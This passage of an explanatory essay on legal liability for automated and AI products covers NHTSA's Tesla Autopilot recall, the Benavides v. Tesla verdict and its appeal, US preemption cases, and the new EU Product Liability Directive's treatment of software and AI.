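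These figures do not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA reviewed crashes, not trips that ended safely, and Tesla's own crash data were incomplete. But NHTSA can find a defect even if a system does not raise the overall crash rate. If a system prevents 100 crashes and contributes to 20 that better monitoring would have avoided, it makes the roads safer, but the 20 crashes are still evidence of a defect.

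No federal safety standard covered steering a car within its lane or checking that its driver was paying attention, so Tesla could not have failed a test of either. The 1966 Act was meant to make cars safe, but the standards issued under it left out this part of safety, which is a drafting gap. The defect test allowed NHTSA to act without first writing a standard, which can take years.

### The software update and NHTSA's doubts

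On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of all its models with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that cars could download without visiting a garage. The update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls such as stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer, according to the description that Teslarati quotes.

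NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera, they could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to Carrier Management (2024).

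By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That 98.8% completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers are attentive. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update was adequate.

NHTSA has since used the same power on Full Self-Driving. In March, NHTSA (2026) upgraded a separate inquiry into crashes in which that system failed to detect that fog, glare or similar conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver too late.

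### Why compliance does not end a lawsuit

A recall fixes cars but does not compensate injured people, who have to sue, usually under state law. The 1966 Act expressly preserves that option by providing that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law judges have developed through their decisions. Federal standards are therefore normally a minimum, and a jury can find that a reasonable maker would have done more.

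The Supreme Court limited this principle in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and argued that the missing airbag was a defect. At the time, the federal standard required carmakers to phase in automatic protection but let them choose between airbags and other devices, such as belts that fasten themselves. The Court held, five to four, that the regulator had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually. A state-law duty to fit airbags would have obstructed that plan, so Geier could not sue over the missing airbag.

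*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) had similar facts and the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan, in a rear seat that had only a lap belt. The federal standard let makers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. The Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because preserving that choice was not an important aim of the regulator, which had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts there were worth the cost.

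A maker that picks a permitted option is protected from lawsuits over that choice only if the regulator had a significant reason to keep the option available. No federal standard covered driver monitoring in Autopilot, so the regulator had made no choice that a lawsuit could override.

Compliance still counts as evidence. Florida courts, for example, presume that a product was not defective if it met a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent the harm in question, but the injured person can rebut that presumption.

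### Benavides v. Tesla

One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he owned the car. Each strikeout disabled Autopilot until he put the car into park and back into drive. The owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this two-lane rural road. Before the crash, the car detected the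 stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but neither sounded an alert nor braked.

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) also argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the plaintiffs had never identified a driver-monitoring regulation that Tesla had broken.

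The judge had let the jury consider whether Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it was not designed for and because it did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

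In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had not ruled when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) last updated its page on the case. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed a brief supporting the company.

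Part of the appeal concerns Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensation, the $200 million in punitive damages is well within it. If it is based only on Tesla's share, the maximum is about $128 million.

Compliance may matter more to punishment than to compensation. In another Autopilot case, *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, Kuntz (2025) wrote for a Florida appeal court that a driver's family could not seek punitive damages. Florida requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter for such damages, and the court saw no evidence of it, partly because Autopilot had complied with all industry and regulatory standards. The court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective. If the Eleventh Circuit follows this approach, Tesla could avoid the $200 million in punitive damages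 and still owe the $43 million in compensation. That would be a reasonable compromise, because a company that follows the available standards in good faith deserves less punishment, but the people it injures need compensation just as much.

### The industry's argument for certainty

Standards are supposed to let a firm know in advance what it has to do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade associations, argues that the Benavides verdict makes liability unpredictable even for a firm that met every standard of its time. A jury in 2025 may find a 2019 car defective because it lacks features that have since become common. The Chamber also points out that the plaintiffs demanded extra safeguards only because the car had Autopilot. A carmaker could therefore reduce its legal risk by leaving out driver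 assistance, even if it would have saved lives. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also opposes the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

Hindsight is a danger, though Florida law already requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. The warning about lost safety features is harder to assess. The Chamber names no carmaker that has dropped driver assistance because of a verdict. A maker that did so would probably lose sales, since McGee said he bought his Tesla because it had the most advanced package.

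Tesla also relied heavily on what other carmakers were doing. It told the court that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only one restricted the roads where the system worked and only four monitored the driver with a camera. NHTSA nevertheless considered Tesla an outlier. Both positions can hold because Tesla compared one feature at a time, while NHTSA looked at the combination of weak monitoring and few restrictions. NHTSA also published its comparison five years after the crash, by which time rivals may have improved.

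Even if Tesla had been typical, an industry's usual practice is a poor substitute for a legal requirement, because the industry sets its own practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning, and the barges they were towing sank. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

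The argument for certainty is strongest when a regulator has made a deliberate choice, and *Geier* already protects such choices. It is weaker for driver monitoring, because no regulator had made a choice that Tesla could rely on. A company that wants more certainty can ask NHTSA to write a standard, though NHTSA may write one the company dislikes.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Since 1985, EU law has let people claim compensation for injuries from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. Directive 2024/2853 updates these rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer can be liable for a dangerous update, or for failing to provide an update needed to keep its product safe.

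Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. A product that meets the legal requirements can therefore still be defective if it fails the first test. Courts apply that test according to what the public is entitled to expect, not what one buyer believed. They consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability it has to learn after the sale, the relevant safety rules and any recall. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

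Suppose an AI fall detector for older people meets every mandatory requirement but fails to detect a man sliding slowly off his chair. He lies on the floor all night and suffers kidney damage. His claim could still succeed, because the court must consider a product's failure to prevent harm if that is its purpose. The court would probably ask whether people slide off chairs often enough that the maker should have planned for it. His claim would be stronger if a brochure promised that the device would detect "every fall".

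Suppose instead that the detector lacked the low-battery warning that a mandatory rule required, and the man lay there all night because the battery had died. If he proves the breach, and the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that the detector was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. Compliance creates no matching presumption of safety. Once the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, breaching one of them could probably trigger the presumption of defectiveness too, if the requirement was meant to prevent the injury.

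The maker has a defence if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. If the law required every detector to wait an hour before calling for help, the maker would not be liable for harm caused by that delay. But if the law set a maximum delay of an hour and the maker chose the full hour, the defence should fail, because the maker could have chosen a shorter delay and still complied. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a maker would struggle to argue that following one forced it to sell a dangerous product.

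People injured by complicated software may be unable to prove exactly what went wrong. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

Under the directive, unlike in the Florida case, another person's fault does not reduce what a maker owes the victim. A court applying the directive to the Benavides crash could have ordered Tesla to pay all the compensation, leaving it to recover a share from McGee. However, the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

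EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to read a statute written for physical goods as covering an app. The person might then have to seek compensation from the state for its delay. So the protection could start later in some countries than in others.

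### Losses outside the defect tests

Defect tests usually take effect after someone has been hurt. Benavides Leon died more than four years before the Autopilot recall and more than six years before the verdict. The threat of a lawsuit can influence a design earlier, but only if the company expects the problem and thinks victims can prove it.

The tests also concern safety. NHTSA can demand a recall of a car that steers into barriers, but not of one whose parking assistant takes ten minutes to park. The EU directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Its preamble says that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it. A borrower wrongly refused a loan or a job applicant unfairly rejected by software would have to rely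 on other laws, such as discrimination or data protection law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

A system that does not help is even less likely to lead to a successful claim. If a hospital's stroke software makes no difference to patients' recovery, an individual patient will find it hard to show that better software would have prevented their disability. Users of an insomnia app that does not improve anyone's sleep have mostly lost the subscription fee, which is an economic loss.

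Sales law fills part of this gap. A separate EU directive from 2019 requires digital products sold to consumers to suit the normal purposes of products of that type and to have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect. This is close to Juran's fitness for use, and it protects the implied needs that the October draft of EN 18286 left out. Someone who buys a chess tutor that gets the rules wrong can demand a correction and, if that fails, money back. But the right belongs to the consumer who made the contract, so it doesn't help the loan applicant, whose bank bought the software. What counts as normal also depends on the other products available. If no chess tutor on the market improves anyone's play, a buyer will struggle to show that hers falls short.
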